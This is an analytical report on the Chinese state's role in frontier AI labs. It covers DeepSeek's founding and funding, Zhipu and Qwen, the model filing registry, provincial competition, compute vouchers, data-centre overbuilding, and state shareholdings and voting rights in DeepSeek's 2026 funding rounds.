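Working under orders is the most serious of the three situations and has the least public evidence. Evidence of it would be something like a PLA instruction to train a particular model, or a lab dropping a commercial project because the military wanted something else. No US agency has published such evidence for any of the eight leading developers. The White House memo on Alibaba comes closest, but the newspaper's report on it concerns the services and data that Alibaba allegedly provided. A company could provide these under orders, for money or to stay on good terms with officials.

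## Who started the labs and who sets their research aims

There is little public evidence that the Chinese state commands a frontier lab, but plenty about who founded the labs, who paid for their early work and who chose what they would study. Analysts who favour the private-initiative framing rely on this evidence. Their strongest argument is that private founders chose to build language models before officials cared much about them, paid for the work with private money, and still decide what to research. Officials mostly took an interest after the labs had succeeded. The companies have also overtaken the institutes that the state does fund and oversee.

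### DeepSeek's beginnings

Liang Wenfeng grew up in a small city in Guangdong, the son of a primary school teacher, and studied AI at Zhejiang University. In 2015 he founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models and managed 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2021. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a translated interview with Liang, describes how the fund set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a supercomputer with 1,100 graphics chips. The next supercomputer cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

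High-Flyer built the second machine in 2021, a year before Washington restricted the A100 and before ChatGPT existed. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a technical paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the same date. It explains that they chose a design with about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's own for 60% of the price, because most AI models at the time were small. They left room for faster links between the chips and added them only when large language models took off. A company preparing for a national race to build such models would probably have bought the faster links at the start.

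One of Liang's business partners recalled a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster but couldn't explain what it was for, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. The partner had thought that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

The hedge fund High-Flyer launched DeepSeek in 2023 with AGI as its declared aim. Liang said at the time that venture capitalists wanted products and a quick exit, so the fund would pay for DeepSeek from its research budget. He was also prepared to redirect some of the money the fund gave to charity. He admitted he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the research and said curiosity was the motive. He compared buying the chips to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

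In July 2024, Liang still had no plans to raise money. He said in an interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself.

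In the 2024 interview, Liang described research at DeepSeek as "entirely bottom-up". Anyone could use the training chips without approval, and managers put more resources into ideas that looked promising. Multi-head latent attention, one of the company's best-known inventions, greatly reduces the memory a model needs. It started as a young researcher's own idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

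A transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, leaked that July, suggests that DeepSeek still works this way. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports that the company has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. But Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round, which suggests that the transcript is real. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's reading of the transcript, says that assigned tasks are supposed to take up no more than half of a researcher's time. Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products, and that "world models", which learn to simulate physical surroundings, were irrelevant to his goal.

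Liang's main goal is AGI, which, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, Chinese policymakers are not pursuing. AI Plus aims to spread AI through the economy, and the government is also backing robots, while Liang sees products as a by-product of research and expects robots to come later, once AI can improve itself.

Most of the evidence about Liang's motives comes from Liang, who, as a founder, has reasons to sound independent. High-Flyer's spending is harder to embellish than his statements. The firm put a billion yuan into chips when Beijing's AI policy was still mostly about applications such as face recognition, so the purchase would have won it little favour with the government.

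### The search for a hidden state parent

After DeepSeek released its R1 model, users of Chinese online forums speculated that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, was secretly behind the company. They had noticed that DeepSeek's Beijing office was at No. 2, Academy of Sciences South Road, and that the academy's computing institute was on the same road, at No. 6.

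*Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, an early 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined DeepSeek's corporate structure and its dealings with officials. It concluded that "no available evidence confirms" the rumours about the academy. DeepSeek's Hangzhou company wholly owns its Beijing one. High-Flyer's research site in the same part of Beijing shared an address with the academy's venture capital arm, but also with Google and Intel. Two months later the House Select Committee, which had good reason to look for a state owner, also traced control of DeepSeek to Liang.

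The Jamestown Foundation found official recognition that, it argues, could have helped analysts spot DeepSeek earlier. The science ministry named a High-Flyer company a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023, which made it eligible for tax breaks and other help. But 8,463 companies in Zhejiang province alone had that status in 2020, so it is weak evidence of official interest in any one of them. DeepSeek's role as one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standard under a 2023 plan is stronger evidence, because it means at least some officials knew about the company well before its V3 model made it famous.

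A secret arrangement might not appear in company records, so these searches can't rule one out. But DeepSeek's street address isn't enough evidence to claim that it has a hidden parent.

### Zhipu and Qwen

DeepSeek is the lab that most easily fits the description of Chinese labs as private initiatives, because its founder could pay for everything. Few other labs had such a founder. Zhipu, now Z.ai, came out of the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory at Tsinghua University, a public institution, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Tsinghua researchers founded it in 2019, and China Daily (2026) lists several local government funds among its backers. The state therefore supported Zhipu's work by funding the university before the company existed, and some local governments later bought shares.

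Zhipu's founders nevertheless describe their aim much as Liang describes his. When the company listed its shares in January 2026, its chairman, Liu Debing, said that since its founding it had wanted to make machines think like humans. But in March the company, which is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, told investors that the commercial value of AGI equals a model's maximum intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens people use.

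In the same filing, Zhipu says its models now run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. Beijing wants AI companies to adapt their models to Chinese chips, but Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so it would probably have had to do this even without Beijing's encouragement.

Alibaba's cloud subsidiary released the first Qwen model in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and now promotes Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses and governments, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba's other AI work is just as commercial. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, research firm Trivium China's study of official filings, lists Alibaba tools including a model for its logistics business, a program that writes up the minutes of video calls and another that generates dance videos. Managers choose projects like these to serve Alibaba's existing businesses, but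 they also have to stay on good terms with the government, which uses Alibaba's cloud services and holds golden shares in some of the company's subsidiaries.

Baidu's history suggests that competitors can influence a company more than official encouragement does. The government had long promoted open-source AI, yet Baidu's chief executive was among the loudest Chinese defenders of closed models until June 2025, when Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Meinhardt and colleagues link the reversal to pressure from the success of other companies' open models.

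### More than 6,000 filings

Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to file generative AI models with the authorities before offering them to the public. The internet regulator publishes part of each record, including the name of the model or tool, the company behind it, the province and the date of approval. The system developed from a 2022 registry for recommendation algorithms, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

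Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, from two datasets. One lists generative AI models and who built or deployed them, and the other lists particular functions, such as generating text, images, video or audio. Qian used the second mainly to see what the leading developers were building.

Private companies have filed the most models every year since 2023, both among filers that train or adapt models and among those that only put someone else's model into a product. The private filers include TAL, a large education company, and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State bodies have become more active but remain well behind. Qian counts three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the server maker Inspur, all state-owned companies.

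Some state institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build general-purpose models, but most public bodies build much narrower ones. Tongji University's engineers filed CivilGPT, a model for civil engineering, and a government office in Guangxi filed one on the laws of China and its South-East Asian neighbours. State-controlled banks had seven customer service assistants. Qian concludes that the state is mostly filling gaps that private companies have left, and calls the result a "free-for-all, not a central plan".

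The study has three limits, all of which Qian acknowledges:

- The registry covers families of models and usually leaves out new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry.
- It leaves out systems that companies use internally, research that never reaches the public (including military work) and services offered abroad.
- Approval usually takes two to five months, so the dates run late.

The gap in coverage probably makes the private share look larger than it is, since ministries and the armed forces have more reason than a start-up to build systems the public never sees. It also weakens another of Qian's findings, that DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders both talk about AGI, are in a minority among the leading developers. A registry of public services will be full of commercial products, and companies don't have to file their long-term research aims with it.

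The state's share also depends on how state affiliation is defined. Trivium China found 3,739 registered tools in April 2025 and attributed about 22% to state-affiliated bodies. Its definition includes any company in which a state fund holds shares alongside private investors, so DeepSeek would count if a state fund held even a small stake.

The quality of a developer's models is a better measure of its importance in frontier AI than its number of filings. In Trivium's count, DeepSeek had three filings, while NetEase, a games and internet company, had 37. In December 2025, 22 Chinese releases ranked above the best American open-weight model in a popular ranking based on users' votes, which Meinhardt and colleagues reproduced. All 22 came from five companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meituan, Moonshot and Z.ai. The wider group of developers that Meinhardt and colleagues describe includes start-ups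 such as Baichuan and 01.AI, large companies such as Huawei, and a state institute, the Beijing Academy of AI. But neither the state institutes nor the state-owned phone companies had a model near the top of the ranking.

The filings are good evidence of who builds AI for the Chinese public but weaker evidence of who decides what to build, since a private company might make a model at a ministry's request and a state-owned one might make a chatbot purely for profit. Qian notes a "possibly state-coordinated" wave of new developers in mid-2023, but the wave could also reflect the new filing rules introduced that year.

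The registry shows that officials learn about a family of models before the public does, but not that they knew what R1 could do, because R1 had no entry of its own. Companies also submit security self-assessments, but the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the earlier registry did not make these public, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the regulator was learning.

### Shared aims and possible conflicts

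The most serious objection to the private-initiative framing is that a lab's origins don't show who would prevail if its founder and the party disagreed. Alibaba and Tencent had private founders too, yet the crackdown that began in 2020 still hit China's big internet companies. A founder may also seem free only because he happens to want what officials want.

Liang shares some of Beijing's aims. In the 2024 interview, six months before the premier invited him to a symposium, he said Chinese AI couldn't remain a follower forever and China needed people at the technical frontier. According to ChinaTalk, he used the phrase "historic mission" when he talked to investors in 2026 about overcoming the chip restrictions. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang said DeepSeek needed them less than its bigger competitors did, because it could get "some noncompliant chips",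 and that it was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If so, DeepSeek was spending its own money on one of Beijing's main goals, apparently without being ordered to.

An observer quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* sees DeepSeek's researchers as having the same mixture of personal ambition and commitment to China's standing. The state also helped train them. Meinhardt and colleagues credit decades of education policy and public research funding with producing the engineers that Chinese labs hire. Liang has said that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model was entirely home-grown.

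Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had to earn money because "the government won't give me a single cent," in the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. In that context, he was talking about whether the state would rescue DeepSeek, not whether it controlled the lab, and the national AI fund joined his funding round soon afterwards. ChinaTalk warns against taking the remark literally, given how much pressure the party could put on a small lab.

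Defenders of the private-initiative framing can accept nearly all of this. If Liang wanted a strong Chinese AI industry before officials paid him much attention, they didn't have to direct him towards it. The export controls also give him a business reason to help Huawei. If Beijing lost interest in frontier models, a contractor would stop work, but Liang would probably carry on for his own reasons as long as he had the money and permission.

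Liang would still need the permission, though, and the defenders have much less evidence on this point. His known departures from official priorities, such as neglecting his chatbot and putting off robots, did Beijing little harm. There is no public record of him pursuing a line of research that officials wanted him to drop.

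## How far Beijing coordinates the industry

Beijing could be organising the industry around Liang Wenfeng even if he chooses DeepSeek's research himself. Coordination means making many actors' choices fit one plan, which is different from controlling a single lab. A government can pressure every lab and still coordinate them badly, for instance if its ministries want different things. It can also coordinate a good deal without speaking to the labs, by deciding where power lines and data centres go.

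Analysts mostly agree that Beijing publishes goals and that provinces and cities compete to meet them with subsidies and favoured companies. Those who see orchestration regard this rivalry as the way the plan is carried out, while those who see weak coordination think it regularly gets in the plan's way.

### Rivalry as part of the plan

The American Affairs essay on industrial policy makes the fullest case that Beijing orchestrates the industry. Provinces that want money from the national AI fund usually have to commit some of their own, and local officials then need to show results. The central government also sets numerical targets, and local officials work out the details. A plan that the industry ministry and eight other agencies issued in January 2026 calls for three to five general-purpose industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in manufacturing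 by 2027.

The best example in *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) is "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the planning commission's 2022 scheme for moving computing work inland. The scheme designates eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres, so that a start-up in Shanghai can train its model on machines in Inner Mongolia. Beijing assigns places their roles instead of letting them compete. The essay compares the scheme with three earlier projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

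In *Beyond DeepSeek: How China's AI Ecosystem Fuels Breakthroughs* (2025), Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributes DeepSeek's success to a "state-backed innovation strategy" of subsidies, public investment funds and official recognition.

Two of her links between DeepSeek and the state depend on doubtful timing. She writes that Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced High-Flyer to turn to AI research, but the hedge fund had already set up its AI company in 2019. She also dates Liang's meeting with the premier to early 2024, about a year too early. She has better evidence for the industry as a whole than for DeepSeek.

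### Rivalry that gets in the way

Lin (2026), a former CIA analyst, argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Lin builds the argument around "involution" (*neijuan*), a popular Chinese word for competition so fierce that everyone works harder and hardly anyone gains.

He describes three forms of competition. Companies undercut each other's prices. For example, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies also poach each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. Provinces finance rival AI companies, including some based in other provinces, because each wants credit for the next DeepSeek.

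Lin and Scanlon partly rely on the same evidence. Both cite the AI plan of Anhui, an inland province, which gives competition with other provinces as a reason for investing. Lin goes further and says that this competition, not Beijing's directives, drove the investment. But the finding about Anhui's plan comes from Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, which also lists Anhui among the provinces whose plans cite the national plan of 2017. Anhui was responding to both Beijing and other provinces, and its plan doesn't show which mattered more.

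The rest of that study gives better evidence that coordination is weak. Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial AI documents from 2017 to 2022. The national plan mentions national security eight times, while the provincial documents they compared with it mention the subject four times in total. Provinces wrote much more about growth, services and applications than about the basic theory that Beijing wanted.

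Local targets for the AI industry far exceeded the national one. The central government aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan in 2020, while the 13 provinces and cities with comparable targets aimed for about 432 billion between them, including 112 billion for the city of Beijing alone. Because they total nearly three times the national goal, the local targets look more like bids for attention than shares of a national plan, especially since one widely cited estimate put the whole core industry at only 57 billion yuan in 2019.

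The city of Beijing has the country's strongest AI industry but was the last to publish a plan of this kind, in May 2023, which suggests that a place can lead the field for years without one.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

China scholars had a version of this argument long before AI. In the 1980s the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how Chinese officials decided on large energy projects. Their work led to the theory, called fragmented authoritarianism, that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among agencies and local governments.

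Much of the theory is about rank. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so neither can give the other a binding order. If a project needs both, they have to bargain or get one of the few leaders above them to decide, and those leaders are busy. A policy that foreigners take for a single decision may therefore be a deal among several bodies, each of which can reinterpret it later.

*China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) applies this tradition to AI, describing four central agencies fighting over who would run AI policy. The 2017 plan put its implementation office in the science ministry. One observer saw this as the ministry's attempt to gain influence over research that others had been leading.

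Zeng also argues that the plan came from below. Fourteen provinces had already published 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and after 2017 some of them relabelled their old plans to qualify for central support. Some of the early plans may have been responses to Internet Plus and Made in China 2025, two national plans from 2015 that promoted AI and smart manufacturing, which would weaken this evidence. But Zeng traces the first provincial plans back to 2009, so Beijing didn't prompt all of them.

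The theory describes the China of the 1980s, and Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that Xi Jinping has since greatly reduced local autonomy, so it fits 2026 less well. It is also hard to refute, because analysts can attribute either a plan's success or its failure to the quality of the bargain behind it. The theory gives good reason to expect friction between Beijing and the provinces, but it doesn't predict how much.

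### The compute voucher

Compute vouchers show how central encouragement and local rivalry combine. Cities and provinces issue them to companies, mostly start-ups, that rent time in data centres to train or run AI models. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, the planning commission endorsed them after a meeting in December 2023, as part of its guidance for Eastern Data, Western Computing. The western data centres were to supply computing power, and the vouchers would help companies pay for it.

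Local governments decide how generous to be. Most cover 30 to 60% of the rental cost, and a typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000. The American Affairs essay gives these terms for four leading cities:

| City | Share of costs covered | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% or 30% | The higher rate is for Chinese chips, the lower for foreign ones |
| Shenzhen | 50%, or up to 60% | The higher rate is for start-ups |
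| Hangzhou | Up to 60% | Single vouchers of up to $1.1 million |
| Shanghai | 80% | For training fees |

A start-up in Beijing that rents a million yuan's worth of computing pays 600,000 yuan after a subsidy if the chips are Chinese and 700,000 if they are foreign. The subsidy steers companies towards a national goal by making Chinese chips about a seventh cheaper at equal list prices, but a company can still choose foreign chips and collect three-quarters as much.

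The vouchers also reward companies for renting instead of buying, and for going wherever the terms are best. They help cities attract start-ups and fill local data centres that might otherwise stand empty. In that case, local governments pay first to get the centres built and then to get someone to use them.

This competition partly defeats the purpose of the western hubs. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer places in the west, which has made the east more attractive for data centres. The planning commission promoted this tool to help move computing inland, but it now also helps rich cities keep that computing.

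Vouchers matter little to frontier labs. Hangzhou's largest is worth about 8 million yuan, less than 1% of what High-Flyer spent on its second supercomputer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says vouchers are enough for smaller, specialised models or for part of the cost of running one. Scanlon counts at least 17 provinces that issue them, which shows that the state supports AI start-ups but explains very little about DeepSeek.

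Since 2024 many local governments have also issued model vouchers, which help companies pay for access to an existing model. Only models registered with the internet regulator qualify, so labs have another reason to comply with the rules.

### Too many data centres

Data centres are a good test of Beijing's coordination because it named eight hubs for them. If coordination works, other provinces would leave most of the building to the hubs, which would fill up with computing work from the coast. Widespread building outside the hubs that Beijing had to correct afterwards would suggest that coordination is weak.

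Other provinces built anyway. Shaanxi was not chosen as a hub but has cheap electricity, and it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reports that China had more than 250 data centres built or under construction by June 2024. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. The official goal was to keep more than 60% in use.

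The empty data centres in Shaanxi are a failure of coordination, but those in the official hubs do not count against orchestration, because local officials there followed Beijing's plan for where to build. That plan was partly mistaken. Models can be trained far from their users, but answering users' questions needs a fast connection, and many western sites lacked the cables. Charlie Chai, an analyst quoted by Malay Mail (2025), said that building in the remote west had made no economic sense from the start.

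American Affairs considers Guizhou a success of specialisation, with more than fifty data centres and fast-growing demand, but The Strategist considers it the clearest failure because the province has made no profit on them despite huge subsidies. The American Affairs essay puts Guizhou's computing power at the equivalent of about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at one site in Memphis. The essay also concedes that provinces such as Guizhou found their roles through their climate, power and land, without instructions from Beijing.

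Beijing eventually stepped in in early 2025, when the planning commission reviewed the whole sector, tightened its scrutiny of new projects and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Builders must now show that they have customers and will reach a minimum level of use. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that more than 100 projects were cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. But many cancellations came before the new rules, so developers had probably noticed for themselves that there were too few customers.

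In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A year later, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties were winning investment from major cities. If local governments are still rushing into AI a year after the Communist Party's leader publicly criticised the practice, he does not closely control it.

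### The centre's own part in the excess

A third view is that Beijing causes the duplication it complains about. Xie (2025), in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, points out that Xi urged officials in September 2023 to build up new technology industries, then criticised them two years later for overdoing it. In October 2025, during the campaign against involution, party leaders called for faster progress towards technological self-reliance. An ambitious official could reasonably conclude that it was safer to build too much than too little.

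Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, similarly says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that once a technology becomes a national campaign, the system mobilises money on a scale that can lead to reckless investment. Chen adds that the correction usually also comes from the top.

On this view, Beijing is good at speeding the industry up and slowing it down, but poor at directing it. This explains the data centres better than either of the main readings does. It also explains why foreigners who look at how much China builds think the state's planning is powerful, while those who look at what gets used think it is disorganised.

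### Price wars between labs

Beijing has campaigned against ruinous price-cutting since July 2025. According to ProMarket, the hope is that companies will spend the money they save on research. If the state coordinated the labs closely, AI would be an easy place to start enforcing the campaign, because officials would have only a few large sellers to call in. Yet in May 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%, and Lin expected its competitors to cut their prices too. No official is known to have objected to DeepSeek's cut.

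DeepSeek's price cut fits weak coordination, but the company may not have defied anyone. The planning commission promised in August 2025 to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI, but The Edge Singapore noted that the commission didn't say which part of the industry it meant. Beijing also has a reason to want cheap models, because its AI Plus targets depend on businesses using them. And a lab that finds a cheaper way to run its model can cut prices without ruinous losses. A price cut that officials had clearly told a lab not to make would be a better test.

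Poaching is a slightly clearer example because the commission specifically asked for an orderly flow of talent. ByteDance and Tencent were still competing for researchers in 2026, including one who had reportedly left DeepSeek.

### The stage and the show

Yu combines the two readings by citing an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans energy, data centres, chips and the training of engineers, and companies use these resources to compete with each other. Yu calls this "managed pluralism".

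The evidence suggests that Beijing has a plan for computing, though the plan often lags behind events. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), Beijing has designated hubs and set minimum levels of use, and a ministry says it can now monitor capacity nationwide. The industry ministry is also working on a national cloud service to sell spare capacity, and w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* reports a target of standard connections between public data centres by 2028.

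Beijing has no comparable public plan for models. A planner short of advanced chips would be tempted to pool them in one or two labs, but China has at least eight companies training broadly similar general-purpose models. Beijing may be deliberately hedging across several labs, but merely allowing them to compete takes much less coordination than choosing and backing them.

Local governments try to influence models in small ways. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. The first payment is direct evidence that the city steers companies towards open release, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, and DeepSeek was publishing its models before the offer became known in July 2024.

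Beijing could gain influence over the labs by controlling the computing infrastructure they use. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year plan for a 2 trillion yuan network of data centres with at least 80% Chinese chips. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had announced the sum 18 months earlier, and that it comes to about $60 billion a year, against $760 billion of planned spending by the largest American cloud companies in 2026. A network of that size wouldn't give Beijing control of the whole industry's computing. But Hao Chen estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market has risen from under 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50%. The more the labs depend on Chinese chips and state-planned data centres, the easier it will be for officials to decide which of them can train the next large model.

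## State money in the labs

The Chinese state can also seek influence over a lab by buying part of it. Between June and October 2026, state investors put nearly 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) into DeepSeek, about a fifth of everything it raised. Only about 2 billion yuan of that seems to have come with voting rights.

### How the money arrives

Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes a layered system with four kinds of investor:

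- **National funds.** The National AI Industry Investment Fund opened in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The money came from the third phase of the "Big Fund", through which the central government invests in the chip industry.
- **Local funds.** Provinces and cities run "guidance funds", which are meant to draw private money into industries that local officials favour. Several local government funds own shares in Zhipu.
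- **State-owned companies.** The phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom have both bought into DeepSeek.
- **Privately managed funds with state investors.** The venture capital firm Monolith runs a fund that invested in DeepSeek. One of the fund's own investors is Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder belongs to a county government.

The state's control over the money weakens with each layer of ownership. Investors in a venture fund normally leave the choice of companies to its manager, so a county in Fujian that part-owns a mining company has no practical way to give DeepSeek instructions. Far fewer layers separate the national AI fund from the labs.

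The fund is also secretive. An industry ministry official said at a press conference on 19 October 2026 that it had invested in a batch of good projects, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The official named neither the companies nor the sums, as 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pointed out. Most of what is known about the fund's dealings with labs therefore comes from DeepSeek's side.

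### What the 90 per cent figure measures

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Chen takes these figures from Zerone, a Chinese data company. They cover the private-equity market as a whole, not the state's share of AI funding.

Committed capital is money that investors have promised to funds. The funds may take years to spend it, and AI labs are a small part of the wide range of companies they invest in. The labs also get a lot of money from outside private-equity funds. Alibaba pays for Qwen out of its own business, High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models, and Zhipu sells shares on the stock exchange.

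The rise since 2021 doesn't prove that the state is investing more, either. If state commitments had stayed the same, a fall of almost 60% in private commitments would have raised the state's share from 79% to 90%. Chen says the government is expanding its role while Western venture capital and rich Chinese investors retreat, but the percentages alone don't show how much each change contributed to the rise.

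### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. The largest backer was Liang himself, with 20 billion yuan, although according to Jiang there had been speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

The terms were unusually good for Liang. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that he manages. They got a claim on DeepSeek's profits but no votes, couldn't expect board seats, and had to keep their shares for five years unless the company listed sooner.

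The national AI fund was reportedly the only exception. It invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and without the five-year restriction, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). That article relays a story in The Information, an American technology publication, which cited two unnamed people.

STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (July 2026) found the national fund listed in the Chinese company register as a direct shareholder with about 0.28% of DeepSeek, while the other outside investors shared 8.52% through a partnership. The register entry, as reported, doesn't mention voting rights. But under Chinese company law, direct shareholders vote in proportion to their capital unless the company's charter says otherwise, so the report about the fund's votes is probably right.

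The price fits as well. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne calculated in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars) that this values the company at about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, a 0.28% stake costs 0.98 billion yuan.

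So the state got better terms than Tencent for a tenth of the money. It also got a very small number of votes.

### The second round

Four months later DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) values the company at 615.5 billion yuan after the round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. A Chinese summary of that story, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), puts the state's share of the money at 27%, compared with 2% in June.

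The 27% can be checked using STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), which lists each new investor's percentage of the second partnership that holds their shares. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57% of that partnership, or about 1.05 billion per percentage point.

| State investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate investment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
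| CITIC Securities, a brokerage | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| The investment bank CICC and a related fund | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | Apparently invested directly | 1.0 |
| Total | | 28.7 |

The total is 27% of the round, the same as The Information's figure. Over both rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money, or about 22% excluding Liang's 20 billion.

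Both percentages are probably a little low because they count funds such as Monolith's as private. Some state money also entered the first round through several layers of ownership. Bank of China, ICBC and other banks hold tiny indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

The percentages also combine the stakes of investors that want different things. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, which gives the brokerage an ordinary business reason to own shares. China Mobile sells cloud services and could use a good model. An insurer needs assets that will grow. Someone in Beijing may have encouraged all of them to invest, but a similar group could have formed around any Chinese company that looked likely to list at a high price.

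### Who has the votes

The second round kept the rule that investors in the partnership have no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The manager of the partnership is a company in which Liang owns 99%. The changes in DeepSeek's registered capital make it possible to estimate who can vote what:

| Shareholder, November 2026 | Approximate share of DeepSeek | Who controls the votes |
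|---|---|---|
| Owners from before June 2026 | 75.3% | Liang |
| Partnership for the second round | 17.3% | Liang |
| Partnership for the first round | 7.0% | Liang |
| National AI fund | 0.4% | The fund |

The estimate assumes that voting power is proportional to shareholding and that no earlier holders sold shares. It also assigns to the national fund the small part of the October increase that didn't go to the partnership. That part is about 0.16% of DeepSeek, the same stake that another 1 billion yuan would buy.

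On these figures, state investors have paid for about 5% of DeepSeek but control about 0.4% of the votes. Liang controls the rest, including the votes on China Mobile's shares. The 5% is close to the stake in itself that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government. It is slightly less than the Chinese state's average stake in the 15 companies that Cheng and Lim studied.

Under Trivium China's broad definition, DeepSeek has been state-affiliated since July 2026, but no change in shareholder voting gave officials the power to choose its research.

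The negotiations are a rare public example of state investors and a lab wanting different things. DeepSeek vetted the investors and turned some away, STAR Market Daily reports. Some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was no room to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure. DeepSeek would presumably have changed the structure if it had been desperate for state money.

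But this disagreement was only about the terms of an investment. An official wouldn't need shareholders' approval to stop DeepSeek from releasing a model, so Liang's 99.6% protects him from his investors but not from the government.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu has had state shareholders for longer than DeepSeek has, but the stock market has become a very large source of its money. It raised about HK$4.9 billion after costs when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and another HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares in July. *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI* (陈, 2026) reports that in September it announced about $5 billion more, $2 billion from shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds. Together these come to nearly $10 billion in nine months. State-linked investors may have bought some of these securities, but Zhipu was not relying on a few local funds.

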